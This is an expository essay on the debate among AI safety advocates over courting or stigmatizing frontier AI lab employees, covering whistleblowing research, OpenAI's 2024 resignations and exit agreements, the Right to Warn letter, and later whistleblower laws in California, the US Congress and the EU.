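# AI lab employees as potential whistleblowers in the debate over stigmatizing lab work

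## How AI safety advocates viewed lab employees before May 2024

AI safety advocates believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and try to prevent one through research, policy work or campaigning. Many belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, or to the rationalist community around the web forum LessWrong. They disagree about how to treat employees of frontier AI companies, usually called "labs", which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some make the ally argument, that advocates should court these employees because people inside a lab can disclose what it hides, object to its plans or put pressure on its managers. Others make the complicity argument, that anyone who stays gives the lab skill and credibility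 and so shares responsibility for the risk. Supporters of this second argument often want lab employees to face social disapproval. The dispute took place mostly on web forums and mostly in the abstract until May 2024, when a run of resignations at OpenAI and the exposure of its exit agreements gave both sides real cases to argue over.

AI safety advocates had helped build the industry they feared. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. He recounted that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence and worried about its safety very early, that OpenAI's founders spoke openly of the damage AI could do, and that some of OpenAI's safety researchers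 left to start Anthropic as a more cautious alternative. The movement also gave OpenAI money and advice. *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?* recounts that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in 2017, that the foundation's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, and that the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours recommended OpenAI as a place to do good.

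People worried about AI risk had several reasons to take jobs at the labs. Safety research, which aims to keep AI from becoming dangerous, needs access to the newest models, and the labs had them. A worried employee might also sway colleagues who had never thought about the risk. If worried people stayed away, the labs would hire others who cared less. Some advocates used this last argument to defend capabilities research too, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful.

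In this dispute, stigma means social disapproval of people because of where they work. Advocates had very different degrees of it in mind. Alexander described the mildest form, glaring a little at a friend who goes into capabilities research. A small community can also tell someone plainly that their job does harm, take lab vacancies off its job boards, or close its events and institutions to lab staff. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went much further in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He imagined a public that regards AI researchers as evil, so that spouses divorce them and landlords refuse to rent to them.

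### What an insider can do

An insider, meaning a current or former employee of a frontier AI company, may come to think that the company is acting dangerously. Only insiders who give outsiders documents or other non-public information about the wrongdoing or danger count as whistleblowers here. Insiders can also object while still employed, in meetings or in public, or resign and say why. Those who only state an opinion, or resign publicly without revealing anything new, are dissenters. An insider can also leave and say nothing, sometimes because of a nondisparagement clause, a contract term that forbids someone to criticize a company.

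The usual terms for such choices come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving an organization or no longer buying from it, and voice means complaining in the hope of change. An employee who dissents on the job uses voice without exit, one who resigns publicly uses both, and one who leaves quietly uses only exit. A whistleblower who discloses information uses voice, whether or not they stay.

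Looking back on his theory, Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, concluded that he had been too timid in praising voice. Voice provides detailed information about what is wrong, which silent exit almost entirely lacks. Exit can even hide discontent entirely when unhappy customers circulate among equally poor suppliers, since each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Researchers who leave one lab for another fit that pattern rather well. Hirschman also expected people to speak up about public dangers. Customers silently stop buying a food that tastes bad, but they protest about one that makes people ill. Protest on such matters can stop feeling like a burden and become rewarding in itself. But he also recognized that anyone who wants a policy changed may stay quiet and leave the effort to someone else.

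Hirschman's framework fits the ally argument better than the complicity argument. He was mostly concerned with customers and members, whose departure matters as a signal and as lost business. When a skilled researcher leaves a lab, the lab loses labour that is hard to replace, and perhaps some respectability. A researcher who leaves silently may therefore slow the company down even if the public learns nothing. Much of the forum dispute came from this difference, with one side focused on what insiders could reveal and the other on what their daily work contributed.

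An older dispute about keeping one's hands clean underlies the debate over lab work. Hirschman quoted with approval a 1971 book on ethical investment that advised selling objectionable shares only after protest had failed, because selling encourages "illusions about moral purity". Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) later argued that people who stay in order to use an institution may make one small concession after another until they do things they would have refused to do on their first day, while those who leave keep a clear conscience but may not help anyone else. According to the essay, those who stay should give a concrete account of what they can "block, document, or escalate".

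### Arguments for goodwill

Alexander made the fullest early case against hostility, and his argument did not involve whistleblowers. He argued that a shaming campaign would do most damage to the companies most capable of feeling shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders relented, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a reply to Alexander, restated the worry that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful developers, leaving reckless ones to develop the technology first. Alexander also listed what the movement could lose. The labs funded good safety teams and gave them the latest models, and AI researchers elsewhere, who were still neutral or friendly, might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen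 see environmentalists. His case depends on the careful companies staying careful, and he was not confident that they would. He wrote, half in jest, that Anthropic would probably build the thing its founders had warned about eventually.

The following March, forum user Eevee🔹 (2023) extended Alexander's argument about companies to individuals in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Eevee🔹 had overheard someone at a party tease a friend for working at a lab, and wanted to stop the habit from spreading. The post said that outsiders rarely know why a person took a job and that people react badly to unsolicited advice. It also argued that the community should not ostracize people who had bet on a different safety strategy, because nobody knew which one would work. After a hostile reception, Eevee🔹 clarified that the plea covered only people doing safety work at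 labs, and said in the comments that joining a capabilities team, with so many other jobs open to engineers, "seems morally wrong".

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023) asked for more empathy and "less vilification of OpenAI". So by then there was enough vilification for a prominent figure to object to it.

### Arguments for disapproval

In 2022, an Effective Altruism (EA) Forum user called agrippa argued for ostracizing people who did AI capabilities research. EA members seemed to agree that this research was about the worst thing a person could do, yet agrippa kept meeting people who did it, and everyone was expected to be polite. Agrippa reasoned that a community that gives status for doing good should take it away for doing the opposite, and that EA members would surely shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry. AI engineers as a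 whole might not care what effective altruists thought of them, but agrippa argued that engineers inside the movement did, much as some members had become vegan because people they admired were.

Several commenters called shunning lab employees self-defeating. They argued that because capabilities researchers far outnumbered safety advocates, shunning might drive people away from safety work altogether, and less careful people would take the vacated jobs. One commenter preferred to treat lab employees charitably because lab jobs effectively taught skills that safety work needed. Asked for a judgment four years later, this commenter conceded that agrippa had been closer to the truth, but added that nobody had distinguished safety from capabilities research clearly enough to know whom to ostracize.

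The distinction between safety and capabilities work was also unclear in the replies to Eevee🔹. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that a person's standing in the community should depend on their career, since most of their effect on the world comes from it. He would respect capabilities researchers less and did not want them as members in good standing without a very good reason, though he remained open to trading with them. He also wanted these conversations to be honest and free of bullying. He treated safety staff differently but distrusted the label, because a company can call a commercial job "AI safety" and hire idealists to do it. In an archived copy of the thread, Habryka's first reply has +60 votes and Eevee🔹's plea has -4. These scores are only weak evidence of the forum's mood, since at least one reader downvoted the plea thinking it defended capabilities staff.

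A commenter called levin argued that a rule against criticism keeps lab employees from learning that others think their work is harmful, and keeps everyone else from hearing their response. If people had confronted staff at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2022, the movement might have trusted the company less. On this view, blunt criticism draws insiders out, which makes it closer to the ally argument than its tone suggests. As an example of what asking could reveal, another commenter, Søren Elverlin, described meeting an Anthropic developer who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, worked on capabilities, and seemed to have thought little about safety.

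In March 2023, commenting on a linkpost by Akash (2023), *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, Miller urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". His essay that May considered only what a backlash would do, not whether it would be good. He argued that AI researchers are used to admiration and can easily find well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity, so most might leave a field that people regarded as evil. The complicity argument depends on this claim that stigma makes people more likely to leave, because otherwise disapproval would achieve nothing. Miller supported the claim with analogies, but one of them counts against his argument. He noted that researchers in long-stigmatized fields such as behavior genetics have become self-selected for thick skins. If the same happened at AI labs, the people most troubled by criticism would leave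 first, and they may well be the most likely to speak up.

### Whistleblowing enters the dispute

Early in 2024 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, argued against working at one even to do safety research. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, he claimed that safety researchers cannot keep up with the complexity their colleagues add by scaling models. He said that their techniques also help turn models into products, and that their findings about dangerous abilities can inspire others to build models with those abilities. He also argued that competition lets managers redirect safety staff to work they never signed up for, and that a visible safety team helps the company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Ellen wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing lab jobs, and said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people"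 join the labs than idealists whose presence made them look good. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that lab work, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

One commenter made the ally argument in the form that lasted. The commenter accepted that safety staff might have no power to slow a lab down, but still thought some should stay because employees, unlike outsiders, could blow the whistle if a lab behaved in a "flagrantly reckless" way. Even employees who failed to prevent a disaster could leave a paper trail of internal warnings for later use. Ellen called this the crux. He would keep some hope that safety researchers at labs did more good than harm if some employees actually disclosed malpractice, but if none did, he did not see when they would ever resist.

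He then advised employees to meet in person with a lawyer experienced in protecting whistleblowers before carefully gathering evidence. The evidence he had in mind concerned copyrighted or illegal material in training data, the treatment of data workers, and products that companies had not tested for the uses they advertised. He said that waiting for a clear sign of extinction risk would mean waiting too long.

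*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* prompted a second exchange about why, as far as Ellen knew, no researcher had yet blown the whistle on their own lab. His opponent answered that there was nothing to reveal, since everyone knew the labs were pursuing AGI and current models were not an existential danger, and that disclosures would come once the danger arose. The same commenter suggested that capabilities engineers might make better whistleblowers than safety staff, because they see more of the company's work and managers cannot so easily dismiss them as professional worriers. If so, shunning only capabilities staff would alienate the more useful potential whistleblowers.

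These commenters argued that disclosure requires someone to be inside a lab. None of them showed that goodwill makes disclosure more likely, and the ally argument can't guide how outsiders should behave unless that is true. An employee whose friends are heavily critical might still stay and disclose, while one whose friends are warm might never disclose anything.

### What moves employees to disclose in other industries

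Research on corporate fraud offers some outside evidence on who becomes a whistleblower. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied who brought to light the reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of cases, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened corporate oversight in 2002, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud had found only 35% of the cases. In their 2009 version, Dyck and colleagues reported that access to information and possible monetary rewards affected who came forward, and that reputation generally mattered little except to journalists on large cases.

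A second study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, followed people who had reported fraud under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the financial costs, while middle and senior managers seemed to avoid them. Whistleblowers could expect about $140,000. The researchers found no evidence of meaningful social harm to whistleblowers.

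The finding about access supports the ally argument's weaker claim, that somebody has to be inside. The finding about reputation is a problem for both camps, since praise and stigma are both reputational incentives. But it may not apply to AI labs, because the fraud studies cover ordinary large companies, whereas a lab employee in the EA or rationalist world may have friends, housemates and a partner who all have opinions about the job. Both studies also start from cases that came to light, so they provide little evidence about employees who saw something wrong and kept quiet. The finding about money probably does apply, and at a lab money can work against disclosure. An employee's vested equity (shares or similar units already earned as pay) can be worth far more than $140,000, and fear of losing it is a reason to stay silent.

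The biggest difference between the pharmaceutical cases and AI labs is the law. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* reports that private suits under laws like the False Claims Act recovered more than $9 billion between 1996 and 2005, and the people who brought them could collect a share. An insider who thinks a lab is training a dangerous model may have no crime to report and no agency that pays for the tip. Ellen's examples of copyrighted and illegal training data are much closer to the cases these researchers studied than the fear of extinction that brought many safety advocates into the field.

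## The 2024 resignations, OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In the first half of 2024, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left the company. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Several other safety researchers left around the same time. Most of them said little at first, and outsiders could not tell whether they had nothing to report or had signed an agreement that kept them quiet.

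### Who left and what they said

William Saunders was the first to resign, on February 15, after three years at OpenAI. He had managed a team of four that studied the inner workings of language models. He announced his resignation on LessWrong without giving a reason, and answered "no comment" when a reader asked for one. Months later he said on a podcast that he had not wanted to work for the "Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*).

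Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He had expected OpenAI to put much more into safety research as its models improved, and later said it never did. He also said he had urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman seemed to agree but changed little.

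Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of Superalignment, announced their departures on May 14. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. In a warm farewell, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote only "I resigned". Three days later he explained that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Of the four, Leike came closest to disclosing something, since outsiders had not known how short of resources his team was.

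More departures followed over the summer. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another Superalignment researcher, and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one unnamed source and could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. Several months later, OpenAI fired him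 over a different document, on safety and security measures, which he had shared with outside researchers. The company said that a line in it about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 was sensitive. Aschenbrenner said that this timeline was already public and that managers told him they were firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo.

OpenAI denied this last part, and a spokesperson said that the concerns he had raised internally and with the board were not the reason he lost his job, according to NDTV. The two sides agree that he shared a document, but disagree about whether it contained anything sensitive and whether the memo counted against him. If his version is right, OpenAI punished him for taking a security problem to the board, which is meant to oversee its managers.

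### How the exit agreement worked

On May 17, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, offered an explanation for the silence. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticizing OpenAI, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

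Companies often pay departing staff extra for a promise of silence, but OpenAI required the promise from people who wanted to keep pay they had already earned. Five days after the first article, Vox published documents from former employees that showed how the arrangement worked. Under the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, leavers would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release, which gives up legal claims, within 60 days. A separation letter repeated the condition. The release contained the nondisparagement clause and a ban on revealing it, so people who had left could not warn those still working there.

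OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and when employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer, the company reminded them that not signing could affect their equity. One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity units but told him he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company occasionally lets staff sell shares for cash.

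Suppose an engineer leaves with vested units worth $2 million. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps them and can sell at the next tender offer, but she can never criticize OpenAI or explain why she doesn't. If she speaks out before selling, she risks losing all $2 million. If she refuses to sign, the papers allow OpenAI to cut the value of her units to zero after 60 days. If she fights that and OpenAI only bars her from tender offers, she still has $2 million on paper but may not be able to spend any of it for years.

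Most departing employees signed. The threat could work even on someone who doubted OpenAI would carry it out. If the engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance of losing her units, refusing to sign costs her $200,000 on average, and she gains only the right to say things she may not yet have decided to say.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI evaluation group METR, signed the agreement but said she had never worried about losing money and had assumed that the nondisparagement clause did not cover reasonable criticism. In her experience, two other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet, and both would remain if the clause were removed. Ordinary confidentiality agreements stopped researchers from using what they had seen at work, and labs could make life harder for critics' colleagues or decline to collaborate with them.

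### OpenAI's retreat

Altman apologized on May 18. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign the exit papers. He admitted that the papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

The documents made it hard to believe that Altman had not known about the clauses. He had signed the incorporation papers on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the nondisparagement clause. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. But when Vox asked how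 the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of former employees. It excluded those whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticize them. In some messages, OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than canceling it. One early employee's message allowed him to criticize OpenAI but not to mention that he had ever been forbidden to, so he wrote back to ask for permission to mention it. OpenAI made no firm promise about tender offers.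 A spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that the company did not expect this to change.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign before any of this came out. TIME put the equity he risked at about $2 million. In simeon_c's LessWrong thread proposing to reward him, Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticize the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. Early reports said that he had given up the equity, and he thought so too, but according to his Wikipedia entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he kept it after OpenAI backed down. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. Aschenbrenner said that he too had refused to sign, turning down almost $1 million in equity. His units had not yet vested, so in his case OpenAI was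 offering equity he did not yet own in exchange for his silence.

Anthropic had used similar clauses. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that it had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements that they could not disclose. He did not accuse the company of threatening vested equity. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that some past severance agreements had included such terms and that the company had begun removing them at the start of June. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to be more careful, acknowledged the agreements publicly only after Habryka's post.

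### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024 a group of insiders published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have little obligation to share it, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

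1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risk, and do not punish such criticism through vested pay.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Where a good anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

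The letter called ordinary whistleblower law insufficient because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet covered by any law. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, gave the example of OpenAI's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities. If managers rushed the tests to meet a launch date, they would break the company's promise but might not break the law, and an employee who noticed could tell only the company.

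Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, the only named signatory then employed at a frontier lab, said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer and wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI.

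Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned how little the signatories had revealed. The letter contains no inside information about any dangerous system, so its signatories are dissenters rather than whistleblowers in the sense used here. The former employees who gave Vox the exit papers fit the stricter definition better, though they exposed how OpenAI treated its staff rather than a danger from its technology.

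The fourth principle drew the sharpest objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in general but thought this version would let safety staff release confidential material whenever they thought they should. He said that labs had always let employees voice worries about AI risk in public as long as they kept secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might expose a launch later. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues had asked for her ethical view of launches even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. If Achiam is right, the ally argument undermines itself, because labs will give insiders less access as outsiders rely on them more for disclosures.

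### What companies have done since

Companies have gone furthest in meeting the Right to Warn letter's first demand, which was to stop using nondisparagement agreements to block criticism about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped their standard nondisparagement terms within weeks of the exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements, although neither change fully covered every old agreement.

Anonymous reporting has also spread, mostly inside the companies. By June 2024 Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for staff who thought it was breaking its own safety policy. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only major lab that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Without the text, outsiders, including people deciding whether to work at a lab,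 can't tell whom its policy protects.

An open culture is harder to verify, because a company can say it welcomes criticism without changing how managers treat critics. A voluntary promise not to retaliate against employees for disclosing confidential information would do little to protect someone who had just embarrassed the company that made it, so progress on retaliation depends on the law.

### What lawmakers have done since

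California acted first with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers able to deal with the problem. It also voids contracts that would prevent such reports. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. They must also publish a safety plan and follow it, and the law protects reports that they have not done so. This partly answers Hilton's example, because breaking a safety promise can now be illegal.

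The protection is narrow, however. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people it covers. The final text protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Unless the company has broken the law itself, the danger they report must also be catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

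They prefer the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law has applied that standard to government workers for decades, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also prevent companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

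The difference would matter to a product engineer who finds that a model about to launch could help criminals shut down hospital computers, at a likely cost of $200 million. SB 53 would probably not cover her, because assessing risk is not her job and the damage falls below the law's threshold. Grassley's bill would let her go to a federal agency as long as she reasonably believed the danger existed.

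That bill was still not law in the autumn of 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, usually in December. Sayidali and colleagues noted in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower provisions. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies did not include whistleblower protections in the minimum they expected from a federal law, but listed them afterwards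 among other measures that deserved attention.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law could remove the protections in California's SB 53 without providing equivalent ones.

The European Union has come closest to the letter's fourth principle. Its AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, starting August 2, 2026. The directive also covers contractors and former employees. It allows people to go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger. Like most whistleblower laws, it protects only reports of illegal conduct, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale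 harm. The EU's AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but European law would probably do little to protect her if her employer found out and fired her.

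## How the 2024 events were used for and against lab employees

In May 2024, an employee who wanted to warn the public about a dangerous but legal AI product had little protection. Some advocates who argued that lab employees could be allies therefore offered insiders money and lawyers. Others asked whether people who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement still deserved trust, and whether safety organizations should keep sending recruits to the company.

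### Offers of money and lawyers

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions to the resignations in *OpenAI Exodus* (2024). In one, Jelle Donders proposed guaranteeing the legal fees of any departed safety researcher who broke a nondisclosure agreement, assuming that these researchers wanted to talk and feared the cost of a lawsuit. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that fees might be the smaller danger, because a court could also award OpenAI damages for harm to its reputation, possibly more than the person owned. A fund would then have to support people after bankruptcy. OpenAI might also sue anyone who promised support before a leak, on the grounds that they had encouraged a breach of contract. Support offered only afterwards would probably be legal, but a frightened employee could not count on it when deciding whether to speak.

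Tristan Wegner warned that labs might stop hiring people who openly worried about extinction if outsiders paid such employees to break their agreements. Joshua Achiam later objected to the Right to Warn letter on similar grounds.

In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer asked colleagues licensed in California to examine the exit agreement. The lawyer had not seen the contracts and was arguing from general principles. A company can't normally impose new terms without giving something in return, and departing employees already had a right to their vested equity. A "general release" also doesn't usually include a promise of lifelong silence. The lawyer thought the agreement was unenforceable unless the employment contract defined "general release" unusually or OpenAI had added some benefit, such as its own promise not to criticize the employee.

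One reader saw little point in free legal help for people who could afford their own lawyers. Another answered that a strong public argument against the contracts would make former employees more willing to speak. A third was thinking of people who would never question their agreement because they wanted "a quiet life", and hoped to free them "so that we can use their information". All this assumes that insiders overestimate the contracts' power over them, but some may have understood their contracts perfectly well and still not wanted a fight.

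A third proposal, also on the EA Forum, was for donors to refund half of any money a whistleblower lost. Its author thought people would care about losing $500,000 they had expected to spend on a house or their children's schooling. The unrefunded half would still show that the whistleblower was sincere. The author guessed that safety foundations would pay between $1 million and $10 million to place one person of integrity inside OpenAI, so the refund would be a low price for an honest account from someone leaving. The post also suggested an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for people who had made personal sacrifices to act with integrity, with investigators to check their stories.

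For the imaginary engineer described earlier, with $2 million in vested units and a one in ten chance of losing them, a promise to refund half would cut the average cost of refusing to sign from $200,000 to $100,000. It would not cover damages if she signed and then spoke. She also would not be free to reveal anything confidential, because the agreement she signed on joining would still apply. The proposal's model was Kokotajlo. Its author called him a whistleblower, but at that point he was a dissenter.

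In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post by the user aysja, METR founder Beth Barnes described reasons for staying quiet that none of these offers would have changed. She thought confidentiality agreements and informal retaliation mattered most, but said many researchers also want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She said the exit agreement had probably influenced her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest.

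Barnes ran an organization that evaluated labs' models, so she may have needed their goodwill more than most former employees did. But Piper, the Vox reporter, said many of the people she interviewed were also more afraid of Altman than of losing equity. Still, the threat to equity had persuaded nearly everyone to sign. Barnes favored clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when that means disclosing confidential information. She also liked the idea of letting employees anonymously attach public corrections to a lab's most important promises, such as a promise to pause development when a model reaches some level of ability.

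Karl Koch later founded a nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, to support concerned people at frontier labs. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Koch, host Nathan Labenz recalled having only friends to consult when he tried to raise concerns about OpenAI's testing of GPT-4.

### What silence tells outsiders

Before OpenAI's exit agreements became public, an outsider could reasonably take a former employee's silence as a sign that little was wrong. When Sutskever and Leike resigned with little explanation, a Twitter user called Mason dismissed the resignations as a "nothingburger", arguing that people who thought their company was about to destroy humanity would break a contract to say so. Mowshowitz agreed that someone who saw a specific, imminent catastrophe would probably speak, but he worried that OpenAI would handle AGI irresponsibly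 at some unknown later date. An employee with that fear never has an obvious moment to risk everything by speaking out, so once the agreements became public, Mowshowitz no longer took silence as strong evidence that former employees had nothing to report.

To illustrate how much the agreements matter, suppose 100 people leave a lab and 50 of them have serious criticisms. If half of the critics speak out, 75 people stay silent, and 25 of those (33%) are critics. An outsider who initially gave each leaver a 50% chance of being a critic should lower that to 33% for the silent ones.

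Now suppose that a nondisparagement clause lets only 5 of the 50 critics speak. Of the 95 employees who stay silent, 45 are critics. That is 47%, barely different from the outsider's starting estimate of 50%, so an employee's silence is almost no evidence of whether they are a critic.

Mason's argument works for the most extreme beliefs. If ten of the 100 employees who left expected a disaster within months, and nine of those ten would speak whatever they had signed, only one of the 91 who stayed silent would be hiding that belief. The argument does not work for ordinary worries about rushed tests or broken promises, because few people would ruin themselves to report those.

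Canceling the clause may not help much either, if Barnes is right about the other pressures. If a fifth of the critics spoke after their release, 40 of the 90 silent leavers, or 44%, would still be critics. Neither OpenAI's defenders nor its critics can therefore use a leaver's silence as proof that the person was content or was a gagged opponent. Even with the clause in force, more than half of the silent people in this example had no serious criticism to make.

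### Former employees in positions of trust

On May 30, 2024, aysja published a list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that more than 500 of them might have signed the exit agreement. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them from it. Several people on the list were evaluating AI models or advising governments, including the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Aysja found it hard to trust evaluators or regulators who might have a legal duty not to criticize one of the companies they assessed.

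As a remedy, aysja asked former employees who were free of the agreement to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a company's notice that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If such an order arrives, the company removes the notice, and readers can infer what happened. The list showed only that the people on it had worked at OpenAI, and aysja later removed three of the prominent names after those people reported that they had never signed the agreement.

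Jacob Hilton, who had been under the agreement and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, disputed aysja's reading of it. According to the post, signers could not do anything that might damage OpenAI's finances, which would have covered a great deal of regulation. Hilton thought the clause in question, which forbade interference with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, was meant to stop people from poaching those relationships. Aysja answered that "interference" often has a broader meaning in contracts, but added a note on June 1 admitting uncertainty about who was right.

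Hilton also doubted that the agreement had much effect on evaluators and officials, who usually avoid criticizing particular companies anyway so as not to seem partisan. After rereading his comment, he decided it had been too one-sided and added that issuing the agreements so widely had been highly inappropriate, and that they did more damage the more prominent and credible the signer was. He thought the important thing was how constrained each person had felt, which outsiders could hardly know, and that some might never have noticed the clause.

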